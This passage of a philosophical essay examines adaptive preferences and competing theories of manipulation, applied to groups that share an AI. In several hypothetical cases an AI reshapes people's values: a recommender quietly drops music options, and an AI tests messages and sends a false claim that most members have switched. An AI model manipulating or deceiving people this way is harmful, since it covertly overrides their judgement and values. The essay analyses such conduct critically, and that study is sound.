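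The political theorist Steven Lukes suggested that the supreme exercise of power may be to give people the desires you want them to have. Elster doubts that rulers can usually do this on purpose. On his account, subjects become content with little because constant frustration would be intolerable to them, not because their contentment is convenient for their rulers. Adaptation can therefore benefit people who did nothing to bring it about, whereas theories of manipulation deal with influence that somebody exerts.

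Elster also distinguishes adaptive preferences from *precommitment* and wishful thinking. In precommitment, the preference comes first and the person restricts her own options to protect it, as some people do by marrying. Wishful thinking changes how a person sees the facts, whereas adaptation changes how she evaluates them. A man who has missed a promotion may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is wishful thinking, or that the top job is not worth having, which is an adaptive preference. By this standard, the fox in the fable is not a pure case of adaptation, because he falsely believes the grapes are sour instead of knowing they are sweet and not wanting them.

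### The freedom to do otherwise

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin pointed out that if freedom meant being able to satisfy one's desires, people could become freer by losing desires, and a ruler could free his subjects by conditioning them to want less. Elster, in the essay for Sen and Williams, agrees that satisfying conditioned or adaptive wants is no measure of freedom, but he thinks that satisfying wants one has deliberately shaped can be. He proposes that a free person is free to do everything she autonomously wants to do. He admits that he cannot say what makes a want autonomous, but he offers a test that rules out adaptation. If I want to do something, am free to do it, am also free not to do it, and know all this, then necessity has not shaped my want, though some other disreputable process may have.

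Suppose Anders herds sheep on a small island where there is no other work, and he has never had the money to leave. He says he is happy and would change nothing. He is free to herd sheep but not to do anything else, so he does not meet Elster's condition. Failing the condition does not show that his contentment is adaptive, because the condition identifies only wants that are *not* adaptive. He might herd sheep even if he could do anything else.

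Elster suggests a second, weaker kind of evidence, which is whether Anders also wants things he cannot have. If he longs for a telescope and a choir to sing in, his wants do not generally shrink to fit his circumstances, and his love of herding probably did not arise that way either. If he wants exactly what the island provides, there is more reason to suspect that it did.

But Anders might want only what the island provides because he trained himself to. For such cases Elster tentatively adds the condition that a change in someone's options should not reverse any of her preferences. If she preferred $x$ to $y$ before, she may become indifferent between them, but she may not come to prefer $y$ to $x$. If she was indifferent, she may come to prefer either one. Suppose Anders preferred building boats to herding until the boatyard closed. If he now likes them equally, he meets the condition,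 but if he now prefers herding, he does not. Indifference would have been enough to end his frustration, so preferring herding looks like the overshooting that Elster associates with adaptation. Learning more about boatyards might also reverse someone's preference, so the condition is useful only after one has ruled out learning.

The condition about freedom also has a weakness, because wants can outlast the necessity that shaped them. Natalie Stoljar gives an example in her chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014). After a factory closed in a small American town, in several families the wife became the main earner, yet both spouses still regarded the husband as head of the household. These wives had more freedom to do otherwise than before, but they had acquired the norm earlier. Likewise, if Anders inherited a fortune tomorrow and stayed on the island, he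 might be staying out of habit. To exclude such cases, Elster's condition would have to hold while the want was forming as well as now, and few people could meet that standard for the values they acquired when young.

### What might be wrong with adapting

People can also fail the condition without anything seeming wrong. Stoljar reports the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's examples of a short person who gives up hope of playing professional basketball and a weak-voiced person who gives up opera. Neither is free to do otherwise, but both are being sensible. Nussbaum contrasts them with Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage because she thought abuse, though painful, was part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum argues that explaining the difference requires an account of what people are entitled to. She would measure people's liberty by "the extent to which they want what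 human beings have a right to have".

The philosopher Serene Khader also appeals to human flourishing, but doesn't think the problem is a lack of autonomy. On her definition, which Stoljar sets out in Veltman and Piper's collection, a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that do not support it, and would not have formed in conditions that do. One of her examples is an elderly Javanese woman who went short of food because she had learned as a child that women, unlike men, could discipline themselves. The woman may have thought carefully about this and be committed to it. Khader objects to the preference because it harms the woman, whether or not it is her own.

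Khader wants a conception of flourishing that is minimal and vague enough for people in very different cultures to accept. Principals who share an AI might agree on such a conception, and it would help them if the AI's influence led one of them to put up with hunger or violence. It does not help with the association's recount, because people can flourish whether they care about old buildings or wetlands.

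Others defend much of what Nussbaum and Khader criticise. Harriet Baber argues that Vasanti may never have preferred abuse. Vasanti had to choose between an abusive home and the street, and she chose the home. She would gladly have chosen a home without abuse, so on Baber's account her preferences had not adapted. Stoljar replies that choosing well among bad options shows that a person is rational, but does not by itself show that she is autonomous. The reply is fair, but Baber's distinction between accepting something and preferring it still matters, because anyone who infers people's wants from their choices will confuse the two.

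Donald Bruckner goes further and defends preferences that really have changed. He describes a widow who, without planning it, gradually stops wanting to share her life with her dead husband and comes to want a new one. It would be cruel to call this change a defect. Bruckner also cites evidence that adapting to circumstances tends to make people feel better about their lives. He therefore presumes that adaptive preferences are rational and autonomous unless the person would not endorse them on reflection. The example shows that adaptation is not always a fault. But his test has the usual weakness of present-endorsement accounts, which is that a thorough enough adaptation also secures the endorsement.

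Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, tries to explain what the bad cases have in common without a theory of flourishing. He starts with the contrast between adaptation and character planning, finds three versions of it in Elster, and argues that none of them works. Elster calls adaptation a purely causal process, but deliberate decisions have causes too. He also calls it unconscious, but so are the processes that make people hungry and sleepy. Finally, he says that drives produce adaptive preferences while higher-order preferences guide planning. Colburn answers with Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman raised to obey her husband, who strongly wishes not to wash the dishes but has a higher-order wish to be rid of such disobedient wishes. If the higher-order wish wins, this third version counts the result as character planning, even if that wish was itself an adaptation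 to a society with no place for independent women.

Colburn's own answer is *covert influence*. An influence on someone's values is covert if it is hidden from her and could not explain her values if she knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes pictures of ice cream too briefly for the audience to notice, and they come to want ice cream. If someone tells them about the pictures, either they find their own reasons for wanting it or the desire becomes an unwelcome craving. In neither case do the pictures alone still explain a sincere preference. Colburn thinks the fox is similar, because he could not go on believing the grapes were sour if he knew that his only reason was that he couldn't reach them. Character planning is not covert influence, because the planner knows what she is doing.

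This explains why adaptation can resemble manipulation even when nobody is manipulating anyone. The explanation fits wishful thinking best, since people tend to give up a belief when they learn there was never any evidence for it. But people often say they stopped wanting something because there was no point in wanting it, and they may be right and still not want it. Colburn's claim that adaptation is always covert therefore seems too strong. His test is better for picking out the adaptations that should cause concern, and the widow's is not one of them, because she knows why her wishes changed.

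David Enoch holds that a preference is faulty when injustice helped cause it. This test handles many of the cases well. Nobody wronged the short basketball fan or the widow, but Vasanti's husband wronged her. It also requires less agreement than a theory of flourishing, since people who disagree about the good life may agree that someone broke a promise. But injustice also causes values that nobody would want to discount, and a simple version of the test would discredit those too. An example is a lawyer's devotion to tenants' rights after a landlord illegally evicted her parents. To avoid this, the test would have to cover only wants that have shrunk to accommodate the injustice.

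### Adapting to an accident and adapting to oppression

In another chapter of Veltman and Piper, Christman applies his theory of autonomy to four women, whose stories he distilled from real ones. Abby was a keen runner until a car accident at twenty-five left her unable to walk. After a period of despair she took up writing and became an accomplished author of short stories. Bernice had a similar accident but never adjusted. She drinks, has cut herself off from her friends, and resents her life. Kaew left Thailand for what she thought was a factory job in Japan. Her employers forced her into prostitution for four years to pay off an exorbitant debt. She then stayed, sent money to her family, and eventually became a manager who helped traffic other young women. Traffickers forced Irina into the same life, but she never stopped hating it and planning her escape.

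Most people will probably think that adapting helped Abby recover her autonomy but made Kaew lose hers, and that refusing to adapt harmed Bernice's autonomy but preserved Irina's. Christman rejects the conclusion one could draw from this, that autonomy depends on whether the circumstances are unjust, because Kaew and Irina faced much the same injustice but responded to it differently.

Christman's explanation is *reflexive self-affirmation*. People act from some sense of who they are, such as a mother, a poet or a rebel. When things go well, acting in that way also strengthens their sense that it is worth being such a person. Abby gets this from writing and Irina from thinking of herself as a survivor, but Bernice does not get it from the life she leads. The requirement is modest, because a person can accept who she is without thinking that her life is going well. It also leaves Kaew's case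 open. She may be autonomous if she sees herself as a resilient woman who supports her family by the only means left to her, but she is not if she accepts her work because she has come to think she deserves nothing better. Christman adds that the woman herself must have a say in which description is true, and that she may need a sympathetic listener to find out.

Stoljar has a strong objection to Christman's earlier test, under which a value is a person's own unless reflecting on its history would alienate her from it. The fox suffers because he wants grapes he cannot have. If this makes him feel at odds with his desire, then giving it up ends the alienation, and by this test adapting makes him *more* autonomous. The same is true of a girl who drops an ambition her family would never allow, since she feels at odds with the ambition and comfortable with the domestic role that replaces it.

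Self-affirmation does not fully answer this, since the girl may be proud of her role. Christman can also appeal to his rule against influences that distort reflection, such as too little education or exposure to alternatives. Stoljar thinks this works, but that deciding how much education or how many alternatives are enough requires moral judgements, so the theory is no longer neutral about values. She finds the philosopher Joseph Raz more explicit on this point, because he makes having adequate options part of autonomy itself. Raz imagines a woman on a desert island who spends all her time evading a wild animal. She makes many intelligent choices, but all of them concern staying alive.

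Stoljar concludes that adaptation to oppression often undermines autonomy, though not all adaptation does. She still thinks explaining why requires a substantive account of autonomy, but no longer one that rules out particular values because of their content. Khader worries that governments will feel entitled to coerce people whose preferences they consider non-autonomous. Stoljar answers that autonomy comes in degrees, and that one non-autonomous preference does not make someone incapable of running their life. Coercing that person would usually take away some of their remaining autonomy.

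A standard of adequate options is more practical for a shared AI than for a whole society. When the principals make the agreement, they can list the options that the AI and its operator must keep open, without needing a general theory of what a person must be able to choose.

### When an AI removes an option

Suppose a music service stops recommending choral recordings to Ines because she closes the app sooner after listening to them, though they remain in the catalogue. A year later she listens to short piano pieces and says she prefers them. The fox in the fable knows about the grapes, but if Ines has not noticed that anything is missing, she has no frustration to escape and has probably just got out of the habit. She is free to search for choral music, but that doesn't count for much under Elster's condition, which requires people to know that they are free to do otherwise. A silent change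 to a feed can therefore reduce what someone wants without causing the discomfort that might have alerted them.

It may also have taught her something. Ines now knows both kinds of music, and Elster would give more weight to the preferences of someone who has experienced both. The service could test this by recommending choral recordings again for a few months. If she goes back to them, her preference for piano pieces depended on what the service showed her. If she doesn't, she may have learned that she likes piano music more, though a year's habit could also explain it.

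In one version of the association's case, people do notice. Suppose its AI used to plan repairs to old buildings, with surveys and cost estimates, until the operator withdrew this function to save money and told the members. Heritage projects became slow and difficult. Over the following months, five of the twelve members who moved to ecology began to say that restoration had always been futile.

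Some of the five may not have changed their values. A member who cares about old buildings as much as ever might think that money for repairs is wasted while nobody can plan them properly. She would support heritage again if the function came back, and the association can ask her whether she would. Another member may have learned from planning by hand how rarely the repairs had lasted. Only those who talked themselves out of caring because caring had become frustrating have adaptive preferences in Elster's sense.

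The other accounts apply differently to this last group. Khader's definition gives no grounds for objection, since supporting ecology is consistent with anyone's flourishing. For Colburn, it matters whether they would still call restoration futile after noticing that they began to think so in the month the function disappeared. For Enoch, it matters why the operator withdrew the function. Withdrawing it to save money is probably not unjust if the agreement allowed it, but it would be unjust if ecology supporters had secretly arranged the withdrawal. Christman would ask whether the members can affirm themselves as people who now care for wetlands. Colburn's question is the most useful to the association here, because the members can answer it without first agreeing about justice or the good life.

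Restoring an option can also make people less satisfied. *The American Soldier*, a study of the United States military that Elster discusses, found more frustration with the promotion system in the services where the chances of promotion were better. One explanation is that good chances created excessive hopes. Elster suggests another, that people began to want promotion again once it seemed attainable. If complaints about heritage spending rose after the planning function returned, they would not show that the members had been better off without the function, though an operator that judged its decisions by satisfaction ratings could easily conclude that they had.

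Such ratings also weaken Elster's reason for separating adaptation from manipulation. He doubted that rulers could deliberately make their subjects content with less. An AI service's operator can remove features for some users, record which losses they stop complaining about, and then remove those features for everyone. Each user still adapts on her own, but the operator chose the losses expecting her to adapt.

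### A bargain after one party's hopes have fallen

Adaptation matters to a negotiated target even when nobody asks for new weights. In an invented example, Ana and Boris share an AI and must divide ten hours of its computing time each week. Each hour is worth as much to either of them as the one before, and if they fail to agree, both get nothing. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems of this kind. It takes each party's gain, meaning the utility of the deal minus the utility of failing to agree, and picks the division that makes the product of the gains largest. If Ana gets $x$ hours, the product is

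$$x(10-x) = 25-(x-5)^2,$$

which is largest at $x=5$. They get five hours each.

Now suppose a fault limits Ana to three hours a week for most of a year. She drops her larger projects, loses interest in them, and becomes content with three hours. Further hours are worth nothing to her, so her utility is $x$ up to three hours and stays at 3 after that. Boris has not changed. When the fault is repaired, they bargain again.

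| Ana's hours | Boris's hours | Product before Ana adapts | Product after Ana adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 × 8 = 16 | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 × 7 = 21 | 3 × 7 = **21** |
| 4 | 6 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 3 × 6 = 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 × 5 = **25** | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

The product still rises with Ana's share up to three hours. Beyond that, each extra hour reduces Boris's gain and adds nothing to Ana's, so the product falls. The solution is now three hours for Ana and seven for Boris.

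What hurts Ana is that she stops wanting *more*. If she had come to care half as much about every hour, each product in the third column would be halved and the division would still be five and five, because the Nash solution does not depend on the scale of anyone's utility. She doesn't have to lose interest completely, however. If hours beyond the third were worth half as much to her as the first three, the product would be

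$$\left(3+\tfrac{1}{2}(x-3)\right)(10-x),$$

which is largest at $x=3.5$. If they were worth less than three-sevenths as much, she would again get exactly three. Raising her hopes would not help her correspondingly. If she were content only with eight hours, she would still get five, because the solution already stops short of that point.

Boris gains two hours a week without persuading Ana of anything, and the new bargain meets the usual standards. Given what Ana now wants, any other division would leave at least one of them worse off than necessary. She has everything she wants, and a survey would find her satisfied. They still have equal bargaining power, because the rule treats their gains alike. Of the two routes by which values can alter a target, this is a changed request, so a safeguard that applied only to changes of weights would miss it.

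By Ana's earlier standard, though, she has lost two of her five hours, and Boris benefits only because a fault made her give up hope. Elster's remark about rulers applies to Boris, since her contentment is convenient for him even if he didn't cause it. He now has a reason not to revive her interest in her old projects, and if he had some control over the computing time, he would have had a reason to let the fault continue. If Ana had instead decided, with all ten hours open to negotiation, that she would rather have fewer projects, the numbers would be the same, but this would be character planning, and Boris would be benefiting from her decision.

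Baber's distinction matters here too. If Ana accepts three hours only because she thinks she can't get more, her utility has not changed, and the Nash solution is still five hours each. An AI that estimated her utility from her requests during the fault would see her ask for three hours every week, wrongly conclude that she was content, and give Boris seven. To avoid this, it would have to ask what she would do with five hours, and preferably let her have them for a while before the parties bargain. Even if a trial showed that her interest had gone, whether the agreement should restore her earlier claim would be a separate question.

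## Manipulation and the idea of bypassing reason

A fault lowered Ana's hopes, and this didn't require anyone to want them lowered. Theories of manipulation, unlike Christman's and Elster's accounts, concern what somebody or something else did to a person. This makes them attractive in practice for people who share an AI, because looking up what the AI did is easier than working out how each member would feel about her past after long reflection.

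An influencer can also change a person's situation instead of working on her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, retells Joel Rudinow's example of a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward. He fools a police officer into thinking he is about to kill himself. The psychiatrist on duty sees through the act, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. The man has tampered with the officer's beliefs but changed only the psychiatrist's circumstances. Some theorists reserve the word "manipulation" for the kind of influence he has on the officer. An operator who withdraws a feature and waits for users to stop missing it falls between the two cases, because he changes their options in order to change their minds.

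### Ordinary manipulation and global manipulation

The encyclopedia entry opens with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, but she plans to do another. Giving her reasons has failed, and he is unwilling to use force. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgement until she relies on his. These are tactics of *ordinary manipulation*. In debates about free will, however, "manipulation" usually means reprogramming all or most of a person's mental states by brain engineering, magic or indoctrination. The entry calls this *global manipulation*, and Mele's Beth, whose devotion to philosophy was engineered, is an example. Some philosophers argue that if such victims are not free, nobody is free in a universe where earlier causes determine everything.

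Ordinary manipulation differs from global manipulation in how it works, not only in how much freedom it takes away. The dean's brainwashers took away Beth's freedom entirely without relying on her judgement, whereas Irving's tactics work through Tonya's. She has to notice his disappointment and consider what she would lose by ignoring it. Ruth's assistant is more like Irving than like the brainwashers, since she read its replies every evening and thought about them. The claim that manipulation bypasses reason therefore fits Beth's case perfectly but is hard to apply to Tonya's and Ruth's.

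### Three ways of bypassing reason

On the strictest version of the bypassing view, the manipulator gets a result without any input from the target's deliberation. The best example would be a subliminal message urging people to drink Coke, if such messages worked as people commonly suppose, which they probably don't. But this version is so strict that none of Irving's tactics count as manipulation.

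Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, adds the case of Jones, who is running for president and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He is very sceptical that God exists or that Scripture is true, but he quotes Scripture at every rally. He expects his listeners to infer that he is like them and to treat this as a reason to vote for him. If he thought they could not draw that inference, he would have no reason to quote Scripture. Jones plausibly manipulates these voters, and he does it by relying on their ability to reason.

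A second version concerns unconscious motives. The philosopher Eric Cave defines *motive manipulation* as influence that works through motives a person is unaware of, rather than through her conscious concerns. Suppose you have reluctantly agreed to go to the theatre with a friend who has a suppressed compulsion to check the stove. Halfway there you stir up the compulsion, she turns back, and you both miss the play. You used a motive she was unaware of to defeat her considered decision to go. The definition fits this case, but Cave does not claim that it covers all manipulation, and it plainly doesn't. Irving, for example, can manipulate Tonya by making her feel guilty, appealing to a concern for him that she knows she has.

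The third version has had the most influence on discussions of technology. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is *hidden influence*, which a person is not consciously aware of and could not easily notice. In their fuller statement, the manipulator also acts intentionally and exploits vulnerabilities in how the target makes decisions. Their account explains what is wrong with a website that uses data about when someone is impulsive to time its offers. It also connects manipulation to autonomy, since people cannot critically examine an influence they haven't noticed.

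Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Tonya usually knows what Irving is doing when he sighs and mentions everything he has given up for her. Nagging and peer pressure are just as open. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds commercial cases. An estate agent may fill a house with the smell of fresh cookies before a viewing, and buyers may feel the pull even if they know why the house smells so good. A company may make its subscription easy to start and exhausting to cancel, and its customers are fully aware of this as it happens.

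Radim Belohrad defends a version of the view that manipulators hide their *intentions*. This view is a good fit for Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while planning to destroy him. It does not fit a teenager who nags for a new phone, because everyone in the house knows what the teenager wants.

The definition also risks being too broad, because many influences escape people's notice without being manipulative, as when someone chooses a brand because she recognises it. Requiring the influencer to exploit a vulnerability excludes some of these cases, but leaves open what counts as exploiting one. It is also unclear what has to be hidden. If it is enough that people do not know how a message came about, then every unlabelled text from an AI is manipulative, however honest it is. Klenk also objects that the definition shifts some of the burden onto victims, because if exposing an influence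 ends the manipulation, it is natural to ask people to get better at spotting it. That is a fair complaint about policy, but it does not show that the definition is false.

Colburn's account of covert influence avoids part of the difficulty, because on his view an influence can be hidden without being covert. For example, a member who did not know that the AI chose the order of her reading list may still care about wetlands because of what she read, even after she finds out.

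### Can good arguments be manipulative?

A defender of the bypassing view may concede that Jones engages the voters' reason but argue that he *subverts* it. Gorin examines several meanings of "subvert", and each fails to cover a case that the next is meant to cover.

The first is direct interference, where the manipulator produces a state of mind that stops reason from working properly. The friend's compulsion is one example, and officials who frighten the public before proposing a security law are another. But some manipulators only exploit a flaw that was already there. Gorin's Dr Rasmussin has a ninety-year-old patient who insists on an expensive treatment that he considers futile. He tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients do not survive it, and avoids saying that 90% do. She decides it is too risky. He has used the well-known tendency of people to respond differently to equivalent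 descriptions, without frightening her or clouding her mind.

Perhaps, then, manipulation stops reason from helping a person achieve her own ends. The patient wanted to extend her life, and the doctor's phrasing led her away from that aim. Gorin offers a counterexample. Jacques believes that life would be meaningless without God, and that a meaningless life would not be worth continuing. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, finds the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. After reflection, Jacques accepts them and takes his own life. Given what Jacques believed, his reasoning worked as well as it could.

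One could then say that reason has a wider function, which is to lead people to do what they really have good reason to do. James fails this standard because he exploits a mistaken view of what makes life worth living. Gorin's last two cases involve no mistake of that kind. In one, I plan to tell you an enormous lie in two months, and until then I try to win your trust by giving you sensible advice and sound arguments. Then I have to leave the country and never tell the lie. In the other, a candidate called Green cares only about global warming, which will not win her the election. She adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them well, wins, and puts her climate policy into effect. If the popular policies were also the right ones, her voters did what they had good reason to do, and did it for those reasons, yet she still seems to have manipulated them.

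Gorin concludes that people can manipulate others with sound arguments, because manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is good. A defender of the bypassing view could reply that my two months of good advice were only preparation for manipulation that never happened. But if you later read my diary, you could rightly feel mistreated. Whether I treated you badly is a separate question from whether anything is wrong with the beliefs you formed. I did treat you badly, but nothing is wrong with those beliefs, because the advice was sensible and the arguments were sound.

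A theory can therefore identify manipulation correctly without identifying which values are a person's own. If someone persuades a member of the association with accurate evidence about wetlands just because he wants her vote, he may have manipulated her, but she has the same evidence an honest friend would have given her. Manipulation can also support a person's own decision. In the encyclopedia entry's example, Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. His conduct may still be objectionable, since a straightforward conversation would have been better.

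### Trickery and pressure

Noggle's early theory treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. He holds that beliefs, desires and emotions have norms or ideals, and that manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and a person's attention should not dwell on what matters less to her decision. Deception is the kind of manipulation that targets beliefs. The account fits Iago well, because he gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and misplaced anger. It partly fits Ruth's case. The admiring replies about her work and the flat ones about her children contained nothing false, but they drew her attention to one side of her life and away from the other.

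Theorists disagree about whose ideals determine whether influence is manipulative. Noggle's early theory and Claudia Mills's use the influencer's own ideals, so someone who passes on misplaced fears he sincerely holds is not manipulating anyone. Others use the correct ideals, whatever the influencer thinks. That second standard is hard for the association to apply, because its members disagree about which emotions suit the draining of a marsh. The first does not require them to settle that disagreement, but it does require the influencer to have a view about which emotions are fitting.

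Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes cases that do not seem to involve trickery on either reading. Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat what he has made. A politician who cares nothing for the environment gives voters good arguments for protecting it, because that is what they want to hear. A school cafeteria manager puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. All three are trying to get a particular result, and none needs the other person to believe or feel anything inappropriate. Not everyone will agree that the cafeteria manager manipulates the pupils, but Mark's threat is hard to describe as anything else.

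Threats of this sort suggest that manipulation is *pressure* that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early example in their history of informed consent. A doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the intimidated patient takes it to preserve the relationship. The patient could refuse without great difficulty, but the doctor has not convinced him that the drug is a good idea. The pressure account fits nagging and emotional blackmail but not Iago, who puts no pressure on Othello. Most of its proponents therefore say only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

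Pressure also affects values less directly than trickery does. A patient who gives in to his doctor changes what he does, but usually knows that his opinion has not changed. Pressure could change his values over time, if he came to believe in the drug because that was more comfortable than resenting the doctor. This would resemble the adaptation that Elster describes.

Some philosophers count influence as manipulation if it fits either account. Kenton and colleagues did so for language agents in 2021, and their definition covers bypassed deliberation, faulty mental states and pressure, provided that the result benefits the agent. Klenk points out that such a list has the false positives of every item on it and leaves designers unsure what to prevent.

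In his more recent theory, published in 2025, Noggle argues that trickery and pressure both manipulate people by leading them into mistakes. Trickery leads to faulty mental states, while pressure leads people to act against their own better judgement. The claim about pressure is doubtful. If Tonya gives in to a week of Irving's nagging because she values a quiet evening more than getting her way, she may have judged correctly, but Irving has still manipulated her.

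Others do without a precise definition. Shlomo Cohen argues that cases are manipulative to the degree that they resemble the clearest ones, and that the metaphor of operating a person like a machine connects them. In a 2025 book, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that any precise definition captures the everyday concept, but he still proposes a legal right against manipulation, with applications to AI, deepfakes and "sludge", which means deliberately making an action harder so that people give up on it. For that purpose, he thinks an approximate definition that picks out what governments ought to regulate is enough. People who share an AI could likewise name the practices they object to before philosophers agree on a definition.

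### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's own theory, influence is manipulative when it aims at an effect and the influencer's choice of method is not explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the other person. A fraudster who writes to a parent in the voice of a distressed child may not care about deceiving anyone as such, and would use any method that brought in the money. The politician is manipulative for the same reason, even though the environmental arguments are good.

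A hypothetical case shows how much the theories differ. Suppose an operator instructs the association's AI to increase support for ecology. The AI tests each of three messages on a separate group of a hundred people and will send the most effective one to everybody.

| Message | People who switch | Hidden influence | Trickery, by correct ideals | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate summary of a wetland survey | 4 | No | No | No |
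| Daily reminders that the reader is failing her grandchildren | 6 | No | Yes, if the guilt is undeserved | Yes |
| A false claim that most members have already switched | 9 | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |

The AI sends the false claim. If the accurate summary had persuaded ten people, the AI would have sent that instead, and members would have changed their minds because of sound evidence. On Klenk's account, the AI would be manipulating people in both cases, because it chooses by the numbers in the second column. That seems right in one respect, because even with the accurate summary, members would have been lucky that the truth was persuasive.

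But the accurate summary gives them no reason to object to the value they acquired. Indifference is a good test of the system, because an indifferent AI will use falsehoods as soon as they work better, but a poor test of an individual change of mind. The members would have reason to replace the AI in either case, but reason to doubt their new values only in the first.

Klenk's account may also be too broad. A friend who tells a joke to cheer you up aims at an effect and is not trying to reveal reasons. Klenk could say that the joke does show you something about your situation, or that it is harmless manipulation, but most people would find the second answer strange. The account works best where one party has a duty to inform the other, as an adviser does. An AI that members consult about how to divide their money has that duty.

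### Does an AI have to intend anything?

Theories that depend on the manipulator's intention have trouble with influence that comes from software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI manipulation as changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent, and notes that some harms of AI influence, such as dependence, are unintentional. A company may let software test designs for its website and adopt whichever keeps customers longest. That design may be one we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it, even though nobody at the company wanted to trick anyone.

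The trickery account seems to give the wrong answer here, because nobody tried to induce a faulty state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several responses. One can drop the requirement of intention, or keep it and deny that the software manipulates anyone. One can also say that the software manipulates in a looser sense, or trace the manipulation to designers who took too little care. Or one can adopt Klenk's theory, which he thinks can apply to the function of a method without reference to anyone's mind. On this theory, a "watch next" button is manipulative if it exists to keep people watching and not to show them why they should.

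Even among people, manipulation does not seem to require full intention. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts look like an attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan does not consciously intend this. Marcia Baron holds that a manipulator need only aim to get the other person to do something and be reckless about how.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks manipulation into four dimensions. Micah Carroll also led the work on changing reward functions that introduced Bob and Diana.

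The first dimension is *incentives*. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward during training. In a causal diagram of a recommender system, an arrow runs from today's recommendation to the user's state tomorrow, and another from that state to tomorrow's clicks, which supply the reward. The system can therefore increase its reward by changing the user's state. A system rewarded only for today's clicks has no such path through the user's state tomorrow. An incentive doesn't show that manipulation occurs, since the system may never learn to act on it. A system could also manipulate people without any incentive, if it copied manipulative passages from its training text.

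*Intent* is meant to separate systems that reliably act on an incentive from those that influence people by accident. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They add that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind and does not relieve designers of responsibility. One proposed sign of intent is that the system adapts when circumstances change. If a system stops flattering users when flattery no longer keeps them talking, and starts alarming them because that does, it is reasonable to describe it as aiming to keep them talking. But researchers do not agree on how to measure intent, and a system's plans may not be visible from outside.

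*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that influence someone knows about is persuasion if she assents to it and coercion if she doesn't. Guilt trips are a counterexample to the claim about coercion. Tonya knows what Irving is doing and resents it, but he has left her more than one acceptable choice, and Carroll and colleagues elsewhere describe coercion as leaving someone only one. Covertness is also hard to establish by asking people, because asking someone whether the AI changed her may prompt her to say yes.

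The last dimension is *harm*, which again raises the problem of choosing a baseline for Bob. For principals who disagree about values, harm to a person's *values* is the hardest of the four dimensions to use. Incentives are the easiest, since the members can examine them without judging anyone's opinions and before the AI has influenced anyone.

### Tarsney's test of better-informed choice

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines manipulation by its effects, which avoids the question of intention. He thinks AI should be held to stricter standards than people, partly because it can produce persuasive content in enormous quantities, and partly because influence that is harmless from one salesman may not be harmless from a system that millions of people trust.

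His standard is what a person would endorse under *semi-ideal conditions*, where someone has shown her all the publicly available information relevant to the question and she has had enough time to think about it. A statement is *deceptive* if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse under these conditions, and *manipulative* if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under them.

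Suppose a member thinks there is a 50% chance that the local wetland will dry out within twenty years, and that after reading everything available she would settle on 60%. A message that lowers her estimate to 40% is deceptive, because it puts her 20 points from her better-informed estimate instead of 10. A message that raises her estimate to 90% is also deceptive, even if every sentence in it is true, because it puts her 30 points away. Tarsney's test for choices is simpler. A message that makes her vote for ecology when she would otherwise have voted for heritage is manipulative if her better-informed self would think ecology the worse choice for her.

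The conditions are deliberately less demanding than those of an ideal observer like Firth's. The person does not have to be perfectly rational or all-knowing, so researchers could approximate the conditions with real people, comparing their choices without the AI, after using it, and after extended study. Tarsney estimates that assessing even one model this way would take thousands of hours, so he proposes training separate AI systems to spot misleading statements and add the missing context. His conditions also protect people from paternalism. An AI that exaggerates the benefits of exercise to get someone off the couch may lead her to do what is good for her, but if she would prefer to stay on the couch if she were well informed, the AI has manipulated her.

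Unlike proponents of the bypassing view, Tarsney judges an influence by the choices it leads to and not by how it works. On his definition, it would not be manipulative for Irving to guilt-trip Tonya into doing exactly what she would choose after careful thought. He accepts this kind of result for AI, since a trusted system may lead people to sensible decisions without making them deliberate. The result is less satisfactory for the members who share an AI, who may reasonably object to guilt trips even from someone who is right.

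A more serious difficulty is that Tarsney's definitions cover beliefs and choices, not changes of value. What someone would endorse when well informed depends on what she values, and that may be exactly what the AI has changed. If Ruth had all the research on careers and families and a free week to consider it, she might still endorse the weekend shifts, because she now puts ambition first. Before the eight months began, the same information and the same week would probably have led her to refuse them. A single message will barely change her values, so it hardly matters whether it is judged by her values before or after. But over hundreds of evenings, each message could be acceptable by the values she held that day, while together they led her to values she would have rejected at the start.

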